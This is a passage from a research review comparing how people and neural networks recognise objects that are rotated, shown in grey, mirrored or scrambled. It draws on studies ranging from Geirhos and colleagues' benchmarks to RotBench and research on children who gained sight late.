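| People, grey, no mask | 95.7% | 93% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Original network, grey | 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.2 |
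| AutoAugment version, grey | 95% | 93% | 2 | 0.3 |

The network figures are rounded to whole percentage points, so a loss of 2 could be anything from 1 to 3. The d′ values for the original network are especially uncertain because its score starts so close to 100%.

The original network lost 14 points on rotated pictures, about nine times the 1.5 points that people lost after a half turn. This exaggerates the gap, because people did not see oblique angles in that experiment, and memory and empty corners hurt the network's score. But the original network's accuracy clearly varied with angle, while Guyonneau and colleagues found people's accuracy stable across 16 orientations. The AutoAugment version lost about 4 points on average, the same as people lost on the masked photographs, though its loss in d′ was nearly twice theirs. So the paper shows that VGG16's frozen features contain enough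 information to detect animals at any angle, and that a new last layer trained on altered pictures can use that information with a loss close to people's. It does not show that a network trained in the usual way has this tolerance.

The vertical flip, which the preprint calls an "upside-down reflection", was meant to correspond to the upside-down pictures in the human experiments. People saw half turns, which also swap left and right, but the difference is probably small for this network because the horizontal flip did not hurt its performance. If so, a half turn lowers d′ by about the same amount for the AutoAugment version as for people, which is the closest match in the whole study. Training on flips seems to have made little difference, since the custom version lost 2 points after training on vertical flips and the others lost 2 or 3 without it. AlexNet did badly on vertical flips when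 choosing among a thousand categories, so the small losses here may be due more to the easy two-way question than to any similarity between VGG16 and people.

Flipping the images horizontally did not change any version's score, to the nearest point. This is expected, because standard ImageNet training includes mirrored copies. None of the human animal-detection experiments that Jérémie and Perrinet compare with their networks tested mirrored pictures, so they provide no human score to compare with this result.

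The match between networks and people is better supported for grey pictures. The networks lost 2 or 3 points and people lost up to about 3. The original network tolerated grey pictures without any re-training, which fits the high accuracy that Eberhardt and colleagues got from VGG16's features on all-grey photographs. The custom version still lost 2 points even though half of its training pictures were grey. In the preprint, Jérémie and Perrinet also re-trained a network on grey pictures alone. It did slightly better than the standard version on grey test pictures but not on colour ones, and it averaged 89% over all angles, against 90% for the version re-trained in colour. VGG16 therefore seems to make some use of colour to find animals, as people do, but to need it little. Its tolerance of rotation does not depend on colour.

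## People and networks sorting objects into sixteen categories (2018 to 2026)

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues asked people and networks to decide which of sixteen everyday objects a picture showed, a harder task than finding animals. The test has since grown into a public benchmark that lets researchers check whether newer networks have caught up with people.

### The 2018 experiments

The categories were airplane, bicycle, boat, car, truck, chair, oven, keyboard, clock, bottle, knife, dog, cat, bear, bird and elephant. Each image was shown for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Sixteen icons then appeared, and the person had 1.5 seconds to click on one, guessing if necessary.

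Geirhos and colleagues ran twelve of these experiments, each with a different way of altering the pictures, and collected 82,880 answers. One experiment compared colour pictures with grey ones, and another used false colours, which reverse every hue but keep its lightness, so that green grass turns purple. A third rotated the pictures by a half turn or by a quarter turn in either direction. The other nine lowered the contrast, added noise, blurred the pictures or distorted them in some other way. The researchers gave the same tests to three convolutional networks that had only their original ImageNet training: GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, which is VGG16 with three more layers.

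People and networks scored about the same on grey and false-colour pictures. People scored slightly higher on three other image changes, including low contrast, and led by more on the remaining seven, including rotation.

The networks also concentrated their answers in a few categories as the changes grew stronger. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 4 bits when an observer uses all sixteen answers equally often and 0 when the answer is always the same. People used the categories roughly evenly throughout. ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong noise a bottle.

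The grey result is less secure than the rotation result. Only three people, one of them an author of the paper, took part in the colour experiment, because several earlier studies, including one by Delorme and colleagues, had already covered the question. Each person classified 640 colour pictures and 640 grey ones. If accuracy is near 90%, the difference between colour and grey, pooled across all three people, has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Delorme and colleagues found that people lost 2.7 points without colour when they looked for animals, so this experiment could only just detect a loss of that size. The false-colour experiment, with six people, adds some support, since a network that relied heavily on colour should have fallen behind people when every hue was wrong.

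Geirhos and colleagues plotted the accuracies for rotated pictures but did not list them, so the figures for people here are rough estimates from a later repeat. In that repeat, four people sorted rotated pictures from the same set, and Xu and colleagues compared their scores with 28 scores on undistorted pictures, which average about 89%. The reported p-values imply that scores after a half turn were lower than undistorted scores in about 97% of possible pairings, and scores after a quarter turn were lower in about 89%. If rotated and undistorted scores vary equally, people averaged roughly 80% after a half turn and 84% after a quarter turn. With only four people, these estimates could easily be several points off, but they suggest that rotation lowers people's accuracy more in this task than in animal detection.

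### Two answers or sixteen

The 2018 result from Geirhos and colleagues conflicts less than it seems to with Jérémie and Perrinet's claim that their network matched people. That network came close to people only after re-training on altered pictures. When it had only ImageNet training, as the three networks in the 2018 study did, it lost 14 points under random rotation.

The number of possible answers also matters. Five of the sixteen categories are animals, so detecting an animal is no longer enough to choose the right one.

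A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an observer gathers noisy evidence for each possible answer and picks the answer with the most. The evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 3.5 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. With two possible answers, the observer is correct 99% of the time. With sixteen, accuracy is 94%, because any of fifteen wrong answers can have more evidence than the right one by chance. If rotation lowers the average for the right answer to 2.5, accuracy falls by 3 points, to 96%, with two answers and by 19 points, to 75%, with sixteen.

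The model also applies to people, and it roughly fits their results. People looking for animals in the masked photographs of Serre and colleagues lost about 4 points after either rotation. In the sixteen-way task, people probably lost between 5 and 10. But the number of possible answers can only magnify a loss of evidence. It can't explain why the networks of 2018 lost more evidence than people did, which depends on what the networks had learned.

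The second half of the 2018 study supports this. Geirhos and colleagues trained convolutional networks directly on several image changes, including rotation. The network trained on rotated images sorted objects turned in the same ways into the sixteen categories more accurately than people did. But training on many distortions didn't prepare a network for a new one. Two more networks, each trained on eight distortions at once, did well on all eight. Each scored only 11 to 14% on a kind of noise left out of its training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

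A researcher could check how much the number of categories matters by scoring the released answers from the 2018 experiments twice, first by exact category and then counting any animal as correct for a picture of an animal. If rotation lowered the networks' accuracy only about as much as people's under the second scoring, the finer categories would explain most of the gap.

### Which changes are hard for both

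Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make…*, used four categories and, in a supplementary experiment, two. They rendered pictures of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals from three-dimensional computer models, which let them control each change exactly. Objects could vary in position, size, rotation within the picture plane and rotation in depth. At the strongest of four levels, size and position varied by up to 60% and both kinds of rotation by up to 90 degrees either way. In all, 89 people took part in ten experiments. Most pictures appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and a mask.

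The experimenters tested how hard each kind of change was by holding it constant while the other three varied. A larger rise in accuracy meant a harder change. With objects on natural backgrounds and the strongest changes, holding rotation in depth constant raised people's accuracy by about 20 points, while holding position constant hardly helped. Size and in-plane rotation fell in between, with size the harder of the two, especially when the pictures appeared for only 12.5 milliseconds. In a further experiment, only one property changed at a time, and people's accuracy stayed almost level however far an object moved or turned within the plane.

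The networks AlexNet and VGG-19 had difficulty with much the same conditions as people, but were more accurate. Kheradpisheh and colleagues take the ranking of conditions by difficulty as evidence that people recognise objects mainly by matching flat templates, because an observer who built a three-dimensional model of each object should have little trouble when the object turns in depth. The ranking also shows that in-plane rotation is one of the easier tests of recognition, so a network that matches people on it may still fall short on harder ones.

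The supplementary experiment, in which people chose only between cars and animals, partly tests the idea that more answers magnify losses. The two-way and four-way tasks gave a similar ranking, but the losses differed in size, at least for objects on a plain grey background. With two answers, accuracy stayed at about 95% and did not fall significantly as the changes grew stronger. With four answers, it fell significantly, by more than 10 points when size and both kinds of rotation varied but position did not. The model predicts this difference, though cars and animals may also simply be easy to tell apart.

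The networks' lead over people is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because Kheradpisheh and colleagues trained a new classifier on the output of each network's last convolutional layer. The 1,200 training pictures varied as much as the test pictures did. Jérémie and Perrinet did nearly the same and got a similar result, though with two possible answers instead of four. Kheradpisheh and colleagues turned no object by more than 90 degrees within the plane, so they did not test upside-down pictures.

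*Inversion Effects in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a small student thesis, tested people and three networks on upside-down pictures. It used Ecoset, a collection of more than 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories chosen to suit human vision. Forty-five people sorted 100 pictures into ten categories, both upright and upside down, seeing each picture for 100 milliseconds. The analysis left out three of them for unusual answers or reaction times. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 did the same task, and all three did significantly worse on the upside-down pictures, by about the same amount. This agrees with the 2018 finding that networks without special training lose accuracy on rotated pictures when they have many answers to choose from.

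The thesis also compared the effect of inversion across the ten categories. For people, it did not differ significantly between categories, although their pattern of answers resembled the networks'. This comparison is weak, partly because the student picked categories on which the networks lost different amounts, so the networks differed across categories by design. With about ten pictures per category, one or two odd photographs could also hide a real difference or create a false one. People saw the same pictures both ways up, so they could remember some of them.

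### What larger training sets changed

In the 2018 experiments every person saw a different random selection of pictures, so errors could not be compared picture by picture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the twelve experiments with the same pictures for everyone. They added five sets of pictures: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The resulting benchmark, model-vs-human, contains 85,120 answers from 90 people. Four people did the rotation experiment and four did the colour experiment, each with 1,280 pictures.

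The benchmark covered 52 networks that differed in design, training method and number of training pictures, which ranged from about a million to 940 million. The table shows a few of them, with accuracy and error consistency averaged over the altered pictures in all seventeen sets. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures.

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
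|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.3 million | 53% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, more data | 940 million | 68% | 0.21 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |

The number of training pictures mattered most for accuracy. Of two ResNet-50 networks with the same design, the one trained on more pictures scored 12 points higher. The large vision transformer and Noisy Student, a convolutional network that learned mostly from labels produced by another network, were more accurate than people on average. The best networks also beat people on twelve of the seventeen sets, including rotation, grey and false colour. So the clear human lead on rotated pictures that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 was gone by 2021, at least against the best networks and when pictures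 were shown for 200 milliseconds.

The gap had not closed for every network. Five versions of ResNet-50 had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. The stronger the training, the worse the network coped with ordinary distortions, and a quarter turn alone caused a 50% drop in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that making a network more resistant to tiny changes also makes it more vulnerable to large ones.

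It is less clear why larger collections help with rotation. One plausible reason is that hundreds of millions of pictures from the web include many that are sideways or upside down, so the network has practised on them. The 2021 team similarly says that CLIP probably saw more grey and low-contrast pictures in training than a standard network did. If so, these networks became tolerant in much the same way as the 2018 networks that trained on rotated copies. A comparison within the benchmark also suggests that the training pictures matter. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that uses altered copies of pictures and no labels, did unusually well with noise and low contrast. Networks given ordinary labelled training on the same altered copies did just as well, so the improvement came from the alterations rather than from SimCLR itself.

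More data did much less to make the networks fail on the same pictures as people. The two ResNet-50s have nearly the same error consistency, 0.21, despite the 12-point difference in accuracy. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 networks, but only seven had lower error consistency. Klein and colleagues later showed that most such differences between networks are too small to trust, so the lack of any steady rise in error consistency matters more than the order within the table.

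On five of the seventeen sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people were still more robust than the networks, and the more accurate networks almost always made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and some other networks with very large training sets agreed more closely with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, the best networks had overtaken people, but the more accurate networks were no more consistent with people in their errors. These twelve include rotation and the colour changes, so on the changes this report covers, the networks became better than people without making more human-like errors.

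Part of that gap arises because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can go. Suppose a person gets 84% of the rotated pictures right and a network 98%. Kappa could not exceed 0.19 even if the person missed every picture the network missed, while two people who both score 84% could reach 1. A fairer test would make the pictures harder for the network until the two had about the same accuracy, and then compare their errors.

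Geirhos and colleagues also compared the networks with each other and found that most made very similar mistakes. They explain this by shortcuts, cues that happen to work on the training pictures and that networks trained on the same pictures all pick up. To check this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same pictures, and found an error consistency of 0.56 to 0.74 on the five newer sets. Error consistency between ResNet-50 and a copy of it trained on repainted pictures was lower on every set, ranging from 0.09 to 0.67. The training pictures therefore shape a network's errors more than its design does. The benchmark is also relevant to whether VGG-16 is a good model of how people find animals. Its average error consistency with people, 0.20, is close to that of ResNet-50, so the benchmark gives no evidence that VGG-16 is unusually human-like.

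CLIP has the highest error consistency in the table. It learned from pictures paired with captions, and it classifies a picture by checking which category's description fits best. To find out why it stood out, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This brought no real improvement, so better labels were not the reason. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a transformer also did poorly, so training with captions was not enough on its own. The advantage seems to come from a combination of captions and network design. In a 2026 re-analysis of 31 networks, several of them newer, Xu and colleagues also found that those trained with text had the most consistently human-like errors.

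### Recognising a turned object and naming its turn

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have become the most widely used systems that recognise objects. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could tell how far a photograph had been turned, without requiring them to say what it showed. Poor results on this test therefore do not show that rotation stops the models from recognising objects.

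Recognising a rotated dog and naming its rotation are separate abilities, and they partly conflict because only the first requires the same answer at every angle. A model whose internal response was perfectly invariant to rotation would recognise a dog at every angle but could not tell how far it had been turned. People are good at both, so they must keep track of the angle as well as the object.

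Niu and colleagues collected 350 photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, and removed those that look much the same in any orientation. Each model received each photograph turned four ways and had to choose the correct orientation from four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Three people judged the smaller set of 50 photographs. The table gives the results on that set when the models answered directly, with the average for the two quarter turns added.

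| Observer | Upright | Quarter turn anticlockwise | Half turn | Quarter turn clockwise | Average, quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 50% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 36% |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the three people also helped to select the photographs, and any photograph that two of them got wrong was dropped. But this effect is far too small to explain the gap between people and networks.

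The last column suggests that some models can detect that a photograph is on its side but not which way it has turned. A model that recognised every sideways photograph but guessed the direction would average 50% on the quarter turns. GPT-5 scored exactly 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close. Niu and colleagues got a similar result when they showed GPT-4o only photographs on their side and asked whether each had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. It answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 that had turned anticlockwise and 259 of the 300 that had turned clockwise, so its answers had almost nothing to do with the direction of the turn.

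Niu and colleagues gave the models captions, depth maps and outlines of the objects, and asked them to reason step by step, but the gains were small and inconsistent. GPT-4o did better when it was asked four times about the same photograph, each time after a further quarter turn. Whatever the starting position, one of the four copies is then upright and another is upside down, and the model usually recognises both. Subtracting the added turn from each answer gives two matching answers for the photograph's original orientation. GPT-4o scored 80 to 88% in all four positions this way. The method needs four answers for every photograph, and it works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

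Niu and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on the task with 1,000 other photographs. It then identified about 80% of the upside-down pictures, up from almost none. But its accuracy on quarter turns swung back and forth, rising for one direction as it fell for the other.

Niu and colleagues suspect that the part of the model that processes the picture passes on too little information about direction, or that the part that handles language does not use it. A tolerance of mirror images would produce the same pattern, though they did not test this. If a photograph of a left-facing dog is turned a quarter turn clockwise, the grass runs down the left edge and the nose points up. In a mirror, the grass runs down the right edge and the nose still points up, which is how a photograph of a right-facing dog looks after a quarter turn anticlockwise. Because a right-facing dog is as ordinary as a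 left-facing one, a system that responds in the same way to a picture and its mirror image cannot tell which way the photograph was turned. It can still tell upright from upside down, because mirroring left and right leaves the grass at the bottom or at the top.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the models in use at the end of 2026. The scores also don't show how well the models recognise what is in a rotated photograph. For image-text models, the best evidence on that is the sixteen-category benchmark, but it covers CLIP and similar classifiers, which do not hold conversations. The benchmark's rotated pictures could be used to test the newer models directly, because human answers to them already exist. A researcher could ask a model which of the sixteen objects a picture shows and then which way up it is, to see whether the model can name the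 object even when it gets the orientation wrong.

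## Recognition without colour in children given sight late, and in networks

People lose at most about three points of accuracy when photographs of animals are shown in grey, and networks re-trained to find animals lose about as much, though the causes may differ. Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Priti Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* that people tolerate grey pictures because newborns, who see colour poorly, have to learn to recognise objects by lightness and keep this ability once their colour vision matures. The researchers tested the idea on children who had missed this early period of poor colour vision, and on networks trained with and without it.

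### Children who gained sight late

Some babies are born blind because dense cataracts cloud the lenses of both eyes. The condition often goes untreated in India, where the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha launched Project Prakash in 2005 to find and treat such children, according to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*. Their retinas keep maturing while they are blind. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, their colour sensitivity reaches normal levels within days of surgery, and their sight is sharper than a newborn's but less sharp than their peers'. They therefore skip most of the period when babies see a blurred, nearly colourless world.

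Vogelsang and colleagues asked patients aged 8 to 26 to name objects in pictures, such as a tree, a bus or a chicken. The Hindu's *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024) reports that the patients saw the pictures in grey first and then in colour. Normally sighted children recognised grey and colour pictures about equally well, but the patients did significantly worse on the grey ones. Poor colour vision can't explain this, because the patients did well at comparing coloured discs even two days after surgery. Vogelsang and colleagues concluded that people who start out with good colour vision come to depend on it too much.

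Wallis and Martin reanalysed the same data in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition* (2025) and reached a different conclusion. The original analysis compared the two groups' losses in percentage points. Because some of the normally sighted children scored close to 100%, Wallis and Martin instead used log-odds, which Xu and colleagues also used to spread out high scores.

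Suppose a patient scores 60% on grey pictures and 80% on colour ones, while a normally sighted child scores 95% and 98%. In percentage points, colour helps the patient almost seven times as much (20 points against 3). In log-odds, it helps both by about 1, because colour cuts the normally sighted child's errors from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100.

On this scale, Wallis and Martin found no sign that colour mattered more to the patients. A model in which colour helped both groups equally predicted the data between 3 and 33 times better than one with a difference, depending on their starting assumptions. The estimates are imprecise, however, so the data are still compatible with a modest difference. At their widest, the intervals for the difference between the groups extend about half a log-odds unit or more in either direction, and half a unit would take someone from 80% to 71%.

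One of the journal's referees, Henrik Singmann, objected that log-odds are not necessarily better than percentages here, and Wallis and Martin agreed that the conclusion depends on which model one finds more plausible. In an earlier version, Wallis and Martin pointed out that everyone saw the grey pictures first, so some of the gain from colour may have come from seeing the same objects a second time. The patients could gain more from this repetition than children who already scored near 100%.

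The patients' blurrier sight is another possible explanation. In *Color Vision Under Blur*, people looked for a named object in sharp or blurred scenes. Colour made no difference when the scenes were sharp but gave a modest advantage when the blur was strong. A patient with blurry vision might therefore gain more from colour whatever happened in infancy. But Altinordu, Boynton and Fine reached the opposite conclusion in *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision*. Testing normally sighted children on pictures blurred to match the patients' sight would help separate the effect of blur from that of early experience.

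### Networks that start with grey pictures

Vogelsang and colleagues also trained AlexNet on grey and colour pictures in four orders: grey throughout, colour throughout, grey then colour, and colour then grey. The network trained on grey then colour recognised both grey and colour pictures well, including those with altered hues. The network trained only on colour, which represented the patients, did well on colour pictures but poorly on grey ones and those with altered hues.

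According to MIT News, the networks that started with grey pictures learned to rely on lightness and changed little once colour arrived. This is plausible because each filter in the first layer has three weights at each point, one each for red, green and blue. These three values are equal in a grey picture, so only the sum of the weights affects the output, and training changes all three by the same amount. Training on grey pictures therefore can't develop a filter that subtracts red from green. Colour pictures allow the weights to change by different amounts, but training changes weights only as far as errors remain to be corrected. A network that already gets most pictures right by lightness is therefore unlikely to develop colour filters.

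Published accounts disagree about the network trained on colour pictures first and grey ones second. MIT News reports that it recognised grey pictures less well than the network that started with grey. Yale Scientific's *Hue's the Thing…* reports that it became very good at grey pictures but lost much of its ability with colour ones. Both results favour starting with grey, but the one in Yale Scientific could be ordinary forgetting, in which a network adapts to its latest training and loses what it learned earlier. If so, it would be weak evidence about infancy.

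A fairer test of the order is to compare it with the same pictures in random order, so that both networks get the same practice. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, using a ResNet that learned without labels from videos of objects. Their infant-like schedule started with pictures at 20 to 36% of their colour and restored the rest in five stages. They then measured errors on pictures with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, using a normalised score on which lower is better. The network trained in full colour scored 90.8, the one with the stages shuffled 87.3, and the one with the infant order 84.8. So more than half of the improvement came from including weakly coloured pictures, and the rest came from their order. Reversing the order gave 94.1, worse than training in full colour throughout.

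Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, modelled infant vision in more detail. They collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity (the ability to detect faint patterns) and colour vision develop from birth to the age of 25, and altered the training pictures to match. For colour, they blended each picture with its grey copy:

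picture at age t = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × colour original

S is the colour sensitivity at that age, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. In the version that balanced accuracy and reliance on shape, one pass through the training pictures represented two months of life.

Lu and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and measured how often their answers followed the shape. Adults follow the shape in about 96% of their decisions. The standard ResNet-50 did so in 34%, and the network trained on all three kinds of development in 85%. Lu and colleagues also trained networks on each combination of the three. Contrast sensitivity alone gave 73%, sharpness alone 41%, and sharpness and colour together 44%. The gain of about 3 points from adding colour to sharpness could be chance, since each figure comes from a single trained network.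 Shuffling the ages reduced the use of shape here too.

Neither of these newer studies included grey pictures among its corruptions. They support the idea that poor early vision can make a network more robust, but suggest that weak colour vision contributes little to this effect. The claim that early training on grey pictures helps networks tolerate them later still rests mainly on the AlexNet experiment.

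### Removing colour, texture or shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues measured how much people and networks depend on colour, texture and shape by removing or disrupting one at a time. They turned pictures grey to remove colour, smoothed fine detail to remove texture, and cut pictures into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts.

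Twenty people sorted 800 photographs into sixteen everyday categories. They saw each photograph once, in one of its five versions, for 200 milliseconds followed by a mask. The table gives each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs and how much of that accuracy remained after each change.

| Observer | Unaltered pictures | Kept without colour | Kept after 6 by 6 shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
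| People | 96.9% | 99.9% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 92.4% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.8% | 62% |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1% | 85.9% | 22% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 98.7% | 24% |
| Vision transformer | 92.9% | 97.7% | 64% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 98.4% | 76% |

People lost essentially no accuracy without colour, and the margin of error on their score is about half a point. ResNet-50 with basic training lost 7.6% of its accuracy, falling from about 95% to 88%. MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, lost 14%. The modern networks came closer to people, and CLIP lost less than 2%.

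Two choices in the design probably exaggerate how much accuracy the networks lost. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas people just had to choose that category. When the researchers accepted the network's top choice instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 94.4% of its accuracy without colour. They also selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with great confidence. That kind of network already found these photographs easy, so almost any change is likely to make them harder for it.

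Jérémie and Perrinet found that their network coped with large shuffled squares but not small ones. People in this study kept 96.5% of their accuracy when pictures were shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid, and 76% in a 6 by 6 grid, where each square was only about 37 pixels wide. So people can also recognise shuffled pictures, and they do much better than a standard network when the pieces are small.

Dependence on colour also varies with the pictures a network trains on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several kinds of images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on other everyday photographs lost little accuracy without colour, while those trained from scratch on the same photographs lost more. Removing colour reduced accuracy substantially on most medical collections, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. It also reduced accuracy noticeably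 on aerial and satellite pictures, probably because colour helps to identify the type of land.

By contrast, *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* reports that face-matching networks trained only on grey images match colour photographs about as accurately as networks trained in colour. Many of the people in popular face collections have at least one grey photograph, but this did not affect the result. Colour may add little to what the rest of the picture shows about a person's identity.

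### Why a lemon differs from a car

Psychologists call an object's colour diagnostic if it helps identify the object. Almost all ripe lemons are yellow, and a lemon in a grey photograph could easily be mistaken for a lime. Cars come in many colours, so a grey photograph of a car still shows what distinguishes it from a truck. An observer who relies heavily on colour should therefore fail to recognise many lemons in grey photographs but hardly any cars.

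An average over categories can hide such a pattern. Suppose an observer sorts pictures into sixteen categories and gets 95% right in each. Without colour, accuracy falls to 50% on lemons and stays the same on the other fifteen categories, so the average falls by 45/16, or about 2.8 points. An observer who loses 2.8 points in every category would have the same average but use colour quite differently.

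The sixteen-category tests are poorly suited to finding this difference. Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 categories, on which Burgert and colleagues modelled theirs, include vehicles, furniture and animals but no fruit, and the elephant is already grey. Food is a better test. Delorme and colleagues' viewers missed more food than usual in grey pictures, and Wurm, Legge and colleagues report in *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision* that colour helps people to name food. Vogelsang and colleagues' pictures mixed objects that have a typical colour, such as the banana that Yale Scientific mentions, with objects that can be almost any colour, such as a bus. If the patients' accuracy fell mainly on objects like the banana, they had learned useful facts about colour. If it fell as much on buses, colour was helping them in some other way, perhaps by separating the object from its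 background.

Burgert and colleagues also split their results by ImageNet's thousand labels. For about 22% of them, removing colour hurt the network at least as much as smoothing out texture did. The labels that depended most on colour included sunglasses, swimsuits, ladles, coffeepots and chains. This doesn't look like a list people would produce, since none of these objects has a typical colour the way a lemon does. Some of this may be an artefact of the labels. ImageNet has two nearly identical labels for sunglasses and two for one-piece swimsuits, so a network often gets these wrong even in colour, and a few extra errors then make a large relative loss. The network may also have learned accidental links between colours and labels in its training pictures.

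Colour can greatly help people recognise objects when they cannot rely on shape. *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams* describes AC, a patient with brain damage and visual agnosia, a difficulty in recognising objects by sight. He named all of the everyday objects he saw in their natural colours, though slowly, but only 15% of those whose colour the experimenters had masked. Healthy people named every object either way. They can use colour too, but shape alone is usually enough for them, so an ordinary test on grey pictures reveals little about how much they use colour.

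### A shared cause or a small effect

People and networks show similar losses on grey animal pictures, but the losses are probably small in both, and they don't require a shared history. VGG16 trained on colour photographs with no early grey stage, yet it lost only 3 points at detecting animals in grey pictures. AlexNet, also trained only on colour, did badly on grey pictures, but it had to name the objects, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about animals. For both people and networks, the lightness of a photograph carries most of the information about what it shows, so any observer that learns to use outlines and texture will cope fairly well without colour, however it learned them.

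Burgert and colleagues' table supports this reading. EfficientNet kept almost as much of its accuracy without colour as people did, and slightly more than CLIP. But after 6 by 6 shuffling it kept 24% of its accuracy, against 76% for people, so it recognises objects in a very different way. A network's score on grey pictures is therefore a weak guide to whether it sees as people do, at least until the test includes enough objects like the lemon. An observer who uses colour should recognise those less well in grey, so the test could show whether people and networks fail on the same objects.

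## Mirror images in behaviour, in the brain and in networks

Flipping pictures left to right did not lower the accuracy of Jérémie and Perrinet's networks, to the nearest percentage point, but the animal-detection experiments with people did not include mirrored pictures. The human evidence comes mostly from studies of memory, reading and the brain. It shows that people tolerate mirrored pictures very well, with one exception that develops when they learn to read.

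### Mirrored pictures and mirrored letters

Biederman and Cooper (2009), in *Translational and reflectional priming invariance*, look back on experiments they published in 1991. After briefly seeing an image of an object, people named it faster and more accurately several minutes later, an effect called priming. The benefit was just as large when the second image was a mirror image of the first. An earlier object with the same name but a different shape helped less, so the benefit was partly visual and not only verbal. *Invariance of long-term visual priming to scale, reflection, translation, and hemisphere* (2001) also found that mirroring the image left priming unchanged.

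Standing, Conezio and Haber (1970), in *Perception and memory for pictures*, showed people 2,560 photographs for 10 seconds each. Up to three days later, people saw two photographs at a time and picked the one they had seen before. They were right more than 90% of the time. Someone who remembered 80% of the photographs and guessed on the rest would score 90%, so people must have remembered over 2,000 of them. Mirroring the photographs for the test hardly lowered the score.

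Standing and colleagues found that people could also learn which way the photographs faced, though less well than their content. Biederman and Cooper found that people could remember an object's position and which way it faced, even though neither affected priming. They conclude that one glance leaves two records, only one of which includes these details.

According to Nakamura, Makuuchi and Nakajima (2014), in *Mirror-image discrimination in the literate brain*, adults who can read find mirrored letters harder to recognise than other mirrored objects. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on…* describes tolerance of mirror images in babies of three to four months, in monkeys and in pigeons. This tolerance helps an animal recognise the same thing from its left and right sides, but it makes it harder for a child to learn that b and d are different letters. *Interpreting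 the orientation of objects* notes that children under about seven often confuse the two.

Learning to read also changes how people see things other than letters. *A cultural side effect* describes studies of adults who had never learned to read because of their social and economic circumstances. They were far worse than readers at telling mirror images apart, even in pictures of tools, furniture and clothes. Adults who had learned to read late, in special classes, did much better than those who never had, so neither age nor childhood schooling can explain the difference. But telling a chair from its mirror image is a different skill from recognising a mirrored chair. The people in Standing and colleagues' photograph memory study could presumably all read, and they still recognised reversed pictures.

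### Which mirror images look alike

Flipping a picture left to right moves as many pixels as flipping it top to bottom, but people and several other species confuse left-right mirror images, such as b and d, more often than top-bottom ones, such as b and p (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024, *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*). The strength of this effect, called mirror confusion, seems to depend on how noticeable an object's features are, according to *Priming effects in reading words with vertically and horizontally mirrored letters*.

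Some cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the ventral stream, show a similar preference. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, a review, describes recordings by Rollenhagen and Olson in which some cells responded more similarly to left-right mirror images than to top-bottom ones, even when the shapes appeared in different places. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports that only a small proportion of cells respond this way.

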